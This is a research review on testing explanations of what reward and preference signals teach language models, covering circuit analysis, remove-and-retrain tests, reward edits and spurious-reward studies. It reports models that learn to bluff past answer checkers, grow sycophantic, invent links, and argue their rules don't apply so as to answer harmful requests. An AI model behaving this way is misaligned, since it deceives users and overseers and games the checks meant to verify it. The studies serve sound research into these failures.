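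The study compared pairs of circuits of equal size for the same task. The faithfulness score measured how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. A second measure, agreement, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, including when the full model was wrong. Among circuits found by four standard search methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score had worse agreement in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

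The choice of replacement signal can make this far worse. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits, made by editing a published one, on a task where a model completes a range of years with a later year. The score favored the wrong circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the errors with zeros, the favored circuit's accuracy was about 26 points lower on average than the other's.

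This probably happens because the replacements also change the inputs to components inside the circuit, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates unusual inputs. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the score switched to favoring the better circuit in 96. Their measure of agreement also relies on replacement signals from other prompts, so it is imperfect too. A tester choosing a circuit to train on should compare several candidates on new prompts, using more than one kind of replacement.

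A faithful circuit may not explain what training changed. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports circuits with faithfulness above 80% on most tasks both before and after fine-tuning, although the model's accuracy improved considerably. A circuit can be faithful to a model that does the task badly, so to explain the training, the tester has to identify how the two circuits differ and show that this difference produces the improvement.

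### Training through a circuit

If a circuit contains the parts of a model that matter for a task, training only those parts should work better than training others. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested this in a small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a set of yes-or-no questions and 500 training examples. Training the 30% of weights that the circuit analysis ranked highest had no advantage over training a random selection of the same size. Both selections preserved the model's general language ability better than full training did, so that benefit came from training fewer weights. Without the random selection, the benefit would have seemed to come from the circuit.

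Training can also make a small circuit sufficient when it wasn't before. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) repeatedly removes a model's least important connections, then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining ones. It keeps each cut only if the model can still do the task and predict ordinary text well.

Across four tasks and eight models, this procedure gave smaller circuits than a standard search of the unchanged model in 30 of 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Repeating the procedure without training gave larger circuits in 29 of 32, so the training caused most of the reduction. On the task with two names, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 with roles documented in earlier research. A comparable circuit from the unchanged model had 61 heads, 36 without documented roles.

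The condensed circuits are easier to study, and at equal size they usually predicted the original model's errors better than circuits from the unchanged model did. But they belong to a model that has learned to work through them. In a retraining test, the same adaptation could make a wrong explanation look right, because a network trained through the wrong connections may learn another way to do the task. Senthil Kumar's random-order control kept the weights frozen, so it doesn't show how much training could improve a random circuit's performance. A tester should also train through random circuits of the same size.

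No published study appears to have trained a fresh model from a circuit description alone. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) comes closest. It trains a small student to match a larger teacher's outputs and the activity of a known circuit inside the teacher, and the student does better than one trained on outputs alone. But the student learns from the teacher's activity rather than from a description of the circuit, and it must already have a weak version of the skill so that the researchers can match its components to the teacher's. Hayes and colleagues mention other work in which researchers compiled programs directly into a network's weights. This builds a model from a description, but people wrote those programs to perform a task and did not claim that another model had learned them.

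A proper test would give the description to someone who has never seen the original model's weights. That person would build a new network with only the described components and connections, then train it. A circuit description doesn't specify which outputs are better, so the network would also need to learn from correct answers or the original model's answers, and those answers alone might teach the behavior. So the tester would also need to train an unrestricted network and several random circuits on the same answers, and check which of these also make the original model's mistakes.

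## Changing what the explanation names and retraining

Training on an explanation alone can show that the factor it names is sufficient for a behavior, but not that it was necessary. Showing that it was necessary requires an edit test. The tester changes the part of the signal that the explanation names, predicts how the trained model's behavior will change, and trains a fresh copy of the base model on the edited signal. Sodhi and colleagues proposed such edits for ARGO's rubrics, and other groups have run similar tests on other signals.

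The prediction should include a size as well as a direction. In terms of log-odds, the exact solution for the two-response example is

log(P_A / P_B) = log(p_A / p_B) + (r_A − r_B)/β

where p is a response's probability before training, P its probability afterward and r its reward. With β at 0.5, the 0.6 points for the premise add 1.2 to the log-odds of A and the 0.4 for tone add 0.8. Removing the premise term should therefore bring A down from 65% to 36%. If A stays at 65%, the premise term made no difference or the edit failed to remove it. If A falls all the way to its starting 20%, the edit probably removed the credit for tone as well.

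The tester also needs a control, such as an equally large edit to a part of the signal that shouldn't affect the behavior. If the control edit lowers acceptance just as much, the drop from the original edit is not evidence for the explanation.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Computer vision researchers used this kind of test, with a random control, before anyone applied it to reward signals. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, evaluated methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. Their procedure is called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

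1. Rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 50%, with the average color.
3. Train five new classifiers from random weights on the altered images.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of classifiers trained after the same share of pixels was removed at random.

If a ranking is good, removing its top pixels should hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. The basic methods that Hooker and colleagues tested did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better.

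On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, classifiers trained on intact images reached 76.68% accuracy. When the researchers removed 90% of the pixels at random, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it. Most of the drop without retraining must have come from showing the classifier images unlike any it had trained on, since a retrained classifier could still find enough information in the remaining pixels to classify most images correctly.

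One problem with retraining is that the new model learns from different data and may rely on different features. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) constructs an extreme case. A simple shortcut and a more complex rule both predict the label, but the complex rule gives the wrong answer in a small group of examples. The dataset is designed so that the complex rule is useless over the whole dataset, and a model trained on everything uses the shortcut. A model retrained without the small group relies on the complex rule, which the original never used. Similarly, if a tester deletes every training example with a sycophantic answer, the new model's behavior may partly reflect a pattern that became useful only after the deletion.

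ROAR scores also depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of the model or the ranking method. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) therefore warns against using these scores alone to compare ranking methods.

### Finding and removing qualities in preference data

For a language model, the parts to remove are qualities of responses, which the tester first has to find. Bhalla and colleagues searched Dolci, an open dataset that includes pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify features in the responses and grouped features that tend to be active together. They then looked for parts of the dataset where a group was more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, by a larger margin than in the rest of the dataset. The comparison with the rest matters because chosen responses may be longer everywhere, which would activate more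 features of every kind. In a second analysis, they started from the prompts and looked at what distinguished the chosen responses to one kind of request.

These analyses predict what training on the dataset will change. To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's preference data, after it had learned to imitate Dolci's example answers. The first analysis explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9), and the second explained 58%. Prediction was harder in the second analysis because its groups of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

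Some of the changes were undesirable. Parts of the dataset favored answers that complied with unsafe requests, and after preference training the model did worse on tests of its safeguards. It also became more sycophantic about speculative physics, wrote more questionable fan fiction, and added more links, almost all of them invented, when users asked about sensitive topics.

Correct predictions of this kind don't show that the named quality caused the change. Bhalla and colleagues therefore edited the training in four ways:

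- **Data filtering** removes the examples, or the individual tokens, that show the quality.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the quality, then leaves it out after training. The model can attribute the quality to the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit.
- **Activation steering** adds a vector during training that already makes the quality more likely, so the weights have less reason to change.
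- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the quality from the reward: r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y), where s measures the quality and λ sets how much to subtract.

They first tried these edits on traits they had planted themselves: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of bringing up goblins. To plant each trait, they rewrote 5% of the example answers to show it and replaced 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which only the chosen response showed it. This was enough to teach every trait. In the goblin experiment, about half of the responses to one set of test prompts discussed goblins. The edits being tested reduced the traits substantially, although filtering individual tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

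A good check before any edit test is to plant a trait and see whether the edit can remove it. If the edit can't, its failure to remove a natural trait is only weak evidence against the explanation.

Edits to the natural behaviors had mixed results. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The best edits also reduced physics sycophancy, questionable fan fiction and invented links on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant.

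A behavior can persist after its apparent source is removed. In the fan fiction case, the researchers filtered out preference examples that matched the relevant patterns, but preference training still increased the behavior somewhat. They found a much larger group of such stories in the example answers the model had imitated earlier, and they suggest that related preference examples amplified the existing behavior. Sycophancy in general was also high before preference training, which hardly changed it. Increasing λ brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before preference training, and increasing λ further reduced accuracy without reducing sycophancy. A tester should therefore measure the behavior before and after each stage of training, and edit the stage that changed it.

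### Changing the weights of a constitution

Editing is easier when the training signal is already a list of named parts. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built such a signal from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the document into 329 rubric items, each describing one behavior and a scale for scoring it. Their experiments used 89 of these, mostly items whose scores varied enough between responses to be informative.

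The researchers worked with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored candidate responses on the 89 items, then ranked the same responses with the constitution in its prompt. The researchers fitted weights so that the weighted sum of the scores predicted the rankings. To train a model, they selected the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. They could then change one or more weights, select responses again from the same prompts and candidates, and retrain.

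The sycophancy experiment is close to the running example. A model rated the same poem or mathematical solution after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. The difference between the two ratings measures sycophancy. In the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. (It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.) The researchers edited the reward as follows:

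r′ = r₀ − k · σ · (g₁ + g₂)

Here r₀ is the fitted reward, σ is its standard deviation over the candidates, and k is the strength of the edit. The score g₁ measures how far a response bends toward the user's opinion, and g₂ measures how far it bends away from that opinion to appear independent. Without g₂, a model could reduce its sycophancy score by contradicting the user. As k increased, the difference between the ratings shrank in all three models, including on written arguments, which weren't in the training data. Some of the difference remained, partly because the scores contain errors.

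Two other edits also worked as predicted. Increasing the weight on conservative arguments and reducing the weight on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, even on seven political topics kept out of training. The changes covered a range comparable to the differences between existing models. Increasing the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, because more helpful answers to the test prompts tend to be less safe.

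Retraining sometimes affected traits it did not target. Changing the political weights left harmfulness fairly stable, but increasing the weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially Gemma. Scores on a test of general knowledge changed little, but some of the fine-tuned models followed instructions less well than they had before fine-tuning.

These results are encouraging, but the setup made success more likely. The candidates were deliberately varied in the quality under study, with one response for each possible rating in the sycophancy task, so a new weight could select clearly different answers. Each setting also had only one training run. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever the model does that scores well, might produce more side effects.

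Their last experiment edited the preference labels instead of the weights. Models recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. When a label went against the stereotype, the researchers reversed it with probability q, which they raised in steps from 0 to 1. Models trained with ordinary neural reward models gave more stereotyped recommendations as q rose, and the bias carried over to movie recommendations. Models trained with the rubric reward changed little, because the rubric has an item for treating people differently by demographic group but no item for which group benefits.

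That helps protect developers from biased labels. But as an explanation of a neural reward model trained on the same labels, the rubric would leave out the bias, and no change to the rubric's weights would reveal the omission. A tester would find it by comparing the job recommendations of the original and retrained models.

### Predicting when a reward teaches bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov predict how large an edit must be to reverse what a reward teaches. In their bluffing tasks, a bluff always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r if the checking program accepts it, or pr on average if the program accepts a share p of honest attempts. Training compares each response with its group's average, so to a first approximation the model should stay honest if pr/b is above 1.

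Suppose b is 1, r is 1.2 and p is 0.77, so a bluff earns 1 and an attempt earns 0.924 on average. In a group with two bluffs and six attempts, the average reward is then 0.943. Bluffs earn more than this average, so training makes bluffing more common. If r rises to 1.4, an attempt earns 1.08 on average, which is more than a bluff earns, and training favors honesty.

The researchers tested this rule in seven combinations of model and task. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they defined as giving at most 20% honest answers. The outcome also depended on the starting model, as the rule implies. With r/b at 1.39, a model with a success rate of 0.66 had a ratio of 0.92, and none of its three runs ended mostly honest. After extra training raised its success rate to 0.77, its ratio was 1.07 and all three runs ended mostly honest. The extra training also changed the model in other ways,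 so the success rate may not explain the whole difference.

Runs slightly below 1 can also end honest, because a model that earns reward only for valid attempts gets better at making them. If pr rises above b before the model stops making attempts, honesty recovers. In the random-reward control described earlier, getting better doesn't earn more reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed, while five with the real checker ended mostly honest and two had unclear outcomes.

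Bottman and Oblomkov recorded their predictions for harder logic problems at a ratio of 0.92 before the runs finished. They gave each run with the real checker a 4% to 13% chance of ending mostly honest, but predicted that these runs would stay more honest than those with random rewards, which would all collapse. The runs with the checker ended 20% to 47% honest, and the others at most 0.2%. The predicted order is more informative than the predicted failures, since three failures would also fit many other theories.

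They also ran an edit test in the strict sense. When a coding model judged whether programs had bugs, runs somewhat above the threshold first moved toward bluffing. The researchers proposed that learning to call correct programs correct also made the model more likely to call buggy ones correct. When they removed the correct programs from training, the model identified 92% of buggy programs after 10 steps, compared with 26% when the correct ones were included. By step 30, however, it called every correct program buggy. The edit confirmed the explanation, although in a single run, and showed that training on correct programs had been preventing this second error.

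The same theory explains why the coding model described earlier called correct programs buggy when the reward for finding bugs was generous. The theory predicted a limit at a ratio of about 2.2, and the model had trained at 3. At a ratio of 2, it still recognized 79% of correct programs. A second coding model recognized 78% at a ratio of 2 but only 52% at 3.

These models were all small (at most 3.8 billion parameters), and many settings had only one run, but thresholds like these would complicate any edit test. In one of the logic tasks, every run with a ratio between 1.6 and 3 stayed at least 97% honest. A tester who cut the reward for honest answers by almost half, from a ratio of 3 to 1.6, would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the reward didn't matter.

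### Correlated factors

An edit can also have no effect because another part of the signal rewards the same responses. Suppose the reward model gives one point to any response that accepts the premise or sounds confident, with nothing extra for doing both. If response A does both and the tester removes the credit for accepting the premise, A still earns its point for confidence, and training still raises it to 65%. The same happens if the tester removes only the credit for confidence. A stays at 20% only if the tester removes both. Testing each edit separately would suggest that neither factor matters, although either one is enough to produce the whole change.

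When several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone, so Hooker and colleagues removed different shares of the pixels, from 10% to 90%. With two named factors, a tester can remove each one separately and then both together. If the signal is a set of preference pairs, the tester can also add pairs in which the two factors don't occur together, such as a tentative answer that accepts the premise and a confident one that corrects it.

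Removing one factor can also make training put more pressure on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for length, with four seeds for each size of penalty. At the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left both confidence and accuracy at the base model's level. This is probably because hedging takes extra words, so a penalty on length also discourages it. A tester studying overconfidence would have seen it increase after removing a factor that seemed unrelated.

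In other cases, the second factor doesn't change. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that correcting preference training for length left a bias toward another attribute in place.

An edit may also remove more than its label suggests, which can make a wrong explanation look right. Bhalla and colleagues tried to remove one formatting habit at a time (bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules or tables) from what Llama-3.1-8B learned. Their edits generally reduced the other habits too. Some of the classifiers they had trained to detect one habit in effect detected heavy formatting in general. The explanation "the data favor bold text" could therefore pass an edit test even if the data favor any kind of formatting. Edits based on sparse autoencoder features were more specific, but they reduced formatting less overall.

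Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish an edit that works from one that moves the pressure to another quality, even if the tester knows the true reward. The tester has to measure the trained models, including qualities the edit didn't target. The researchers surveyed 30 published attempts to correct reward biases, and none reported enough of these measurements to rule out such a shift.

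### Combining the two tests

Together, the retraining test and the edit test distinguish cases that neither can separate alone:

| Training on the explanation alone | Removing the named factor from the signal | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior appears | Behavior disappears | The factor accounts for most of the behavior |
| Behavior appears | Behavior remains | The factor can teach the behavior, but so can another part of the signal |
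| Behavior doesn't appear | Behavior disappears | The factor matters, but only together with something the explanation omits |
| Behavior doesn't appear | Behavior remains | The explanation is probably wrong |

The third case fits the earlier example of a reward model that gives credit for confidence only in answers that accept the premise. Retraining from an explanation that mentions only confidence wouldn't teach a model to accept premises, but removing the credit for confidence from the original signal would still stop a model from learning to accept them confidently.

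Most results will be partial, and comparing their sizes can help. If the parts of a signal add up, the share of the change in log-odds that the explanation reproduces alone should equal the share that disappears when the tester removes the named factor. In the first example, both are 1.2 out of 2.0, or 60%. In percentage points they differ slightly, at 25 and 29 out of 45. When either factor earns the full point, the explanation alone reproduces 100% of the change, and removing the named factor eliminates none of it. If the first share is much larger than the second, the tester should look for another part of the signal that rewards the same behavior. If it is much smaller, the explanation probably omits a condition, or the edit removed too much.

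## Telling a wrong explanation from a misleading run

A retraining run can mislead in two ways. In a false pass, the retrained model behaves like the original even though the explanation is wrong or almost empty. In a false failure, the explanation is right but the retrained model doesn't acquire the behavior. Much of the best evidence on both comes from mathematics, where researchers can compare any reward with one that only checks the answer.

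### Rewards that work for the wrong reason

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, on several rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In the last column of the table, each reward is treated as a hypothetical explanation of the reward for correct answers.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points | Recovery score |
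|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 | 1.00 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 0.93 |
| The same, using only questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 | 0.83 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 0.74 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 | 0.47 |

Retraining from the claim "this signal gives rewards at random" would recover about three quarters of the improvement, well above the pass mark of one half suggested earlier.

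The gains came largely from a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then predicted the code's output, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Without any training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" raised accuracy at least as much as that opening did, so retraining from the explanation "The signal rewards Python code" would also recover about half the gain or more.

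Measuring how often the model uses code, as well as its accuracy, shows that this explanation is wrong. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the model used more code at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. A model trained to write Python should keep writing it. The explanation therefore matches the original signal on accuracy but not on how the model reaches its answers.

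The results also depended on the model family. Rewards unrelated to correctness did little for most Llama and OLMo models and made some worse. The sentence about Python cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

### Disputes over the cause

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had already seen the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this on a newer problem set. Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar account, in which uninformative rewards push the model from reasoning toward retrieving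 stored answers.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated how well the untrained models could do with better prompts and sampling settings. Some of the training may therefore have taught only the format of the test. The sentence about Python raised the base model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Measured from the higher figure, the coin flip gains 6.4 points and the correct reward 14.1, so the recovery score drops from 0.74 to 0.45. This correction is rough, because the trained models might also benefit from a better prompt. Still, a tester should try several prompts on the base model before calculating any recovery score.

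Other researchers looked at the training algorithm, GRPO, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability, typically to 20% above or below its old value. Wu and colleagues point out that a token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, while a token at 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random.

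Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. In their runs with the same model, the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose when they removed it. Random rewards also raised the score of a Llama model that had learned to reason by imitation from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable. They think stronger models benefit more because fewer of their responses are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. On harder problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving.

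The newest evidence makes it unlikely that memorized test problems are the whole story. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained checkpoints from different points in the development of OLMo-2-7B, an openly documented model, on newly generated arithmetic problems:

- Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average.
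- At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, from a start of 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3.
- Slightly later, after the developers had begun training on more specialized data, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, from 13.5%.

The same test would therefore give a false failure on the early checkpoint, a fair result on the middle one and possibly a false pass on the late one. But the effect was erratic. Four of the eight random-reward runs on the late checkpoint produced most of its gain, and the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from that stage.

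*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the cause an open question because the studies used different models, prompts and settings. But in all the rival accounts, much of the improvement came from something already in the model, whether a habit, a stored answer or a skill it rarely used.

### When the base model supplies the behavior

Chat models usually have some tendency to agree with users, so a test of the sycophancy explanation runs the same risk. If the base model accepts a false premise in 20% of its answers, about 83% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one that does (1 − 0.8⁸, treating the answers as independent). Most prompts will therefore produce a sycophantic answer that training can amplify, and many different signals could amplify it. A retrained model that matches the original is then weak evidence for the particular explanation used to retrain it.

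*Mirage or Method?* gives a way to spot this risk before training. It links surprising results, such as gains from random rewards, to a high pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. A tester can measure any behavior the same way by sampling, say, 16 answers per prompt from the base model. If the behavior appears at least once for most prompts, the shuffled-score and generic-rubric arms are essential.

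The shuffled arm needs more than one run. If random rewards bring out a behavior in half of all runs, as they did with the late OLMo checkpoint, a single run of it will miss the effect half the time, and three runs will all miss it one time in eight.

The training prompts can also supply part of the behavior. Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions in their training prompts with random tokens and assigned rewards at random. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A tester should therefore keep the explanation out of the training prompts, where it could act as an instruction, and use identical prompts in every arm.

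The most convincing matches involve behavior that the base model rarely shows and that only this explanation predicts. For example, many models accept false premises, but a model that accepts them from users who claim expertise and corrects everyone else is much less likely to arise by accident.

### A bad reward or a failed optimizer

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object to judging a learned reward by the policy it trains. If the policy is bad, the reward may be wrong, or the reward may be right and the training algorithm may have failed to maximize it. The policy alone doesn't reveal which. (They also describe the reverse error, a wrong reward that trains a good policy, as in the grids of Michaud and colleagues.)

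They propose comparing two rewards directly, with a measure called EPIC. It first removes potential shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between the rewards over a chosen set of situations:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. In a simulated maze, new agents trained on two learned rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. New agents trained on two other learned rewards, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, did far worse, although the agents trained alongside those rewards had done well. In that case, the large EPIC distances correctly indicated that the rewards were at fault.

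But a small distance doesn't show that a reward is correct. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that was correct except near one remote spot, which it overrated. Its distance was only 0.02 when measured on random movements, yet agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst of the other rewards. Adding an expert's movements to the random ones raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixture reached the spot more often. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on situations unlike their training data, where the rewards' scores are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built this way can guarantee in general that a small distance means a small loss.

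EPIC also ignores the scale of a reward, even though scale matters when training includes a KL penalty. The reward model and the judge in the two-response example have an EPIC distance of zero, yet response A ends up with a probability of 65% after training on the reward model and 45% after training on the judge.

A better reply to the objection is to train on the original signal again with the settings of the retraining run. If this reproduces the original model's behavior, the algorithm can teach that behavior to that base model. The explanation might still be harder to optimize than the original signal, so the tester should also check whether the judge's score rose on held-out prompts. If the score rose but the behavior didn't appear, the algorithm worked, and the explanation or the judge is at fault. If the score stayed flat, the run didn't test the explanation.

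Repeating the retraining with a second algorithm also helps. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on random rewards, which should change nothing on average because no answer earns more than any other. RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms designed to follow that average closely, left accuracy flat and raised it only when the rewards were correct. GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another, so an effect that appears only under GRPO may come from the algorithm.

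The tester can also estimate what perfect training would do without training anything. The exact solution multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(r/β), so it is enough to sample responses from the base model, give each one that weight, and calculate the weighted share that shows the behavior. Of 1,000 responses in the two-response example, about 200 are A and 800 are B. With the judge's score of 0.6 and β at 0.5, each A counts exp(1.2), or 3.32, and each B counts 1:

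(200 × 3.32) / (200 × 3.32 + 800) = 45%

If the retrained model shows the behavior only 22% of the time, training fell well short of the optimum for the judge's scores. But if the estimate itself is 22%, a better optimizer is unlikely to help. The tester should make the same estimate for the original signal, since real runs often stop short of the optimum. The estimate becomes unreliable when β is very small, because a handful of responses then receive nearly all the weight. The tester can then take the highest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt and measure how often these show the behavior.

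### Signals that give too little to learn from

A correct explanation can fail because its reward is too sparse. Wu and colleagues ran into this with their arithmetic problems, whose answers often have many decimal places. Under the usual rule of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the model almost never earned a reward and training was unstable. They replaced the rule with a graded one:

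r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The full version adds a tiny number to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. In one example, the correct answer is about 8,586.0. An answer of 8,586.4 gets no reward under the old rule but about 0.80 under the new one, and 8,600 gets about 0.50. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with the new reward. The explanation "The signal rewards accurate arithmetic" describes both rules, but a tester who had tried only the old rule might have rejected it.

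The opposite problem is saturation. If a judge gives nearly every response full marks, as happened with the science rubrics, the algorithm has few differences in score to learn from. Shao and colleagues confirmed the extreme case, in which a reward that was always zero left the model unchanged. A finer scale or a stricter reading of the criteria can help with both problems, but either one changes the judge's instructions, so the tester has to freeze them again and repeat the agreement check.

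Exploration fails when the base model almost never shows the behavior. If the behavior appears in one of every 1,000 responses, a group of eight will contain an example for only about one prompt in 125. Training will then rarely reinforce the behavior, even if the judge would reward it. Similarly, *Checking the Checkers* says that a model can't learn a reward hack if it is too weak to produce the exploit. It cites a case where Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had prepared it, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

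Taking more samples per prompt, or using prompts that naturally elicit the behavior, may solve the problem. If not, the tester can first train the base model on a few examples of the behavior. Every arm must then start from this new model, and the new model's rate of the behavior replaces B in the recovery score.

### The same reward on another starting model

Two models can show a behavior equally often and still respond differently to training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. With the same reward for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. In another experiment, they trained two checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the difference came from the models.

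In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b character training, using synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it a constitution with five rules, including one against causing harm. They then trained the resulting models and the ordinary gpt-oss-20b with a reward for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems.

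After 60 steps, the ordinary model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82%, while the character-trained models were at 60%. By step 120, the rates were about the same, so character training had mainly slowed the change. Training on a constitution without the rule against harm slowed it about as much, which shows that such effects are hard to predict from what the earlier training taught.

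The result of a retraining test could depend on when the models are compared. Suppose someone trains the original model from the ordinary gpt-oss-20b and the retrained model from a character-trained version, using the real reward for both. If both started at 8%, the recovery score at step 60 would be about (60 − 8)/(82 − 8), or 0.70. The real reward would seem to miss almost a third of the effect, even though no explanation could be more accurate. By step 120, the gap between the two models would have nearly disappeared.

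Models with similar rates can also reason differently. At the end of training, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after the model argued that its rules didn't apply, for example by calling a shiv "just a small weapon". For the ordinary model, the figure was 34%. A tester who compared only the answers would have called the models equivalent.

Outside researchers often can't get the checkpoint a developer started from, so they may have to use a released model that has already gone through character training. If so, they need to train one copy of that model on the original signal and another on the explanation, then compare the two copies with each other, not with the developer's original model.

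Testing a second base model from a different family helps guard against false passes, because the two models are less likely to share the same hidden tendency. Suppose the explanation recovers 75% of the change on the first model. On the second, the base rate is 10%, the original signal raises it to 40%, and the explanation raises it to 12%. The explanation then recovers only 2 of the 30 points, or 7%, so the first model's existing tendencies probably account for most of its 75% recovery. But if the original signal also reaches only 12%, the second model couldn't learn the behavior from either signal, and the comparison can't be used to judge the explanation.

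### From pattern to next run

| Observed pattern | Likely causes | Next run |
|---|---|---|
| The retrained model matches the original, and so does the shuffled-score arm | The base model already has the behavior and almost any training brings it out | Test a behavior that is rare in the base model, or run all arms on a second model family |
| The retrained model is close to the original, but the generic-rubric arm isn't far behind | The judge's own taste overlaps with the original signal | Train on prompts where the generic judge and the original signal disagree |
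| The judge's score rises but the behavior doesn't appear | The explanation omits something, or the judge misapplies it | Rescore the answers with a stronger judge and with the original signal, correct whichever part failed, and retrain |
| The judge's score stays flat | Sparse or saturated scores, poor exploration, or a weak optimizer | Use finer scores, more samples per prompt or a second algorithm |
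| Rerunning the original signal doesn't reproduce the original model | The settings, prompts or base model differ from those of the original run | Correct the setup and rerun the original signal before testing any explanation |
| The behavior appears late and is still increasing when training stops | A weaker signal or a more resistant starting model | Continue the original and explanation arms for the same number of extra steps |
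| The explanation works on one base model but not on another | The first model supplied the behavior, or the second can't learn it | Run the original signal on the second model |
| Runs on the same signal differ widely | Unstable training | Add paired seeds to every arm |

The invented sycophancy figures from the setup section fit the row about the generic rubric. The base model gave sycophantic answers 20% of the time, the original model 44%, the model trained on the explanation 38% and the one trained on the generic rubric 35%. Training on the generic rubric alone therefore produced 15 points of the original model's 24-point increase over the base model.

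The shuffled-score arm shows where those 15 points came from. If it also ends near 35%, almost any training would have produced the rise, so the judge has little to do with it and the table's first row applies. If it stays near 20%, the judge's preferences are the likely cause.

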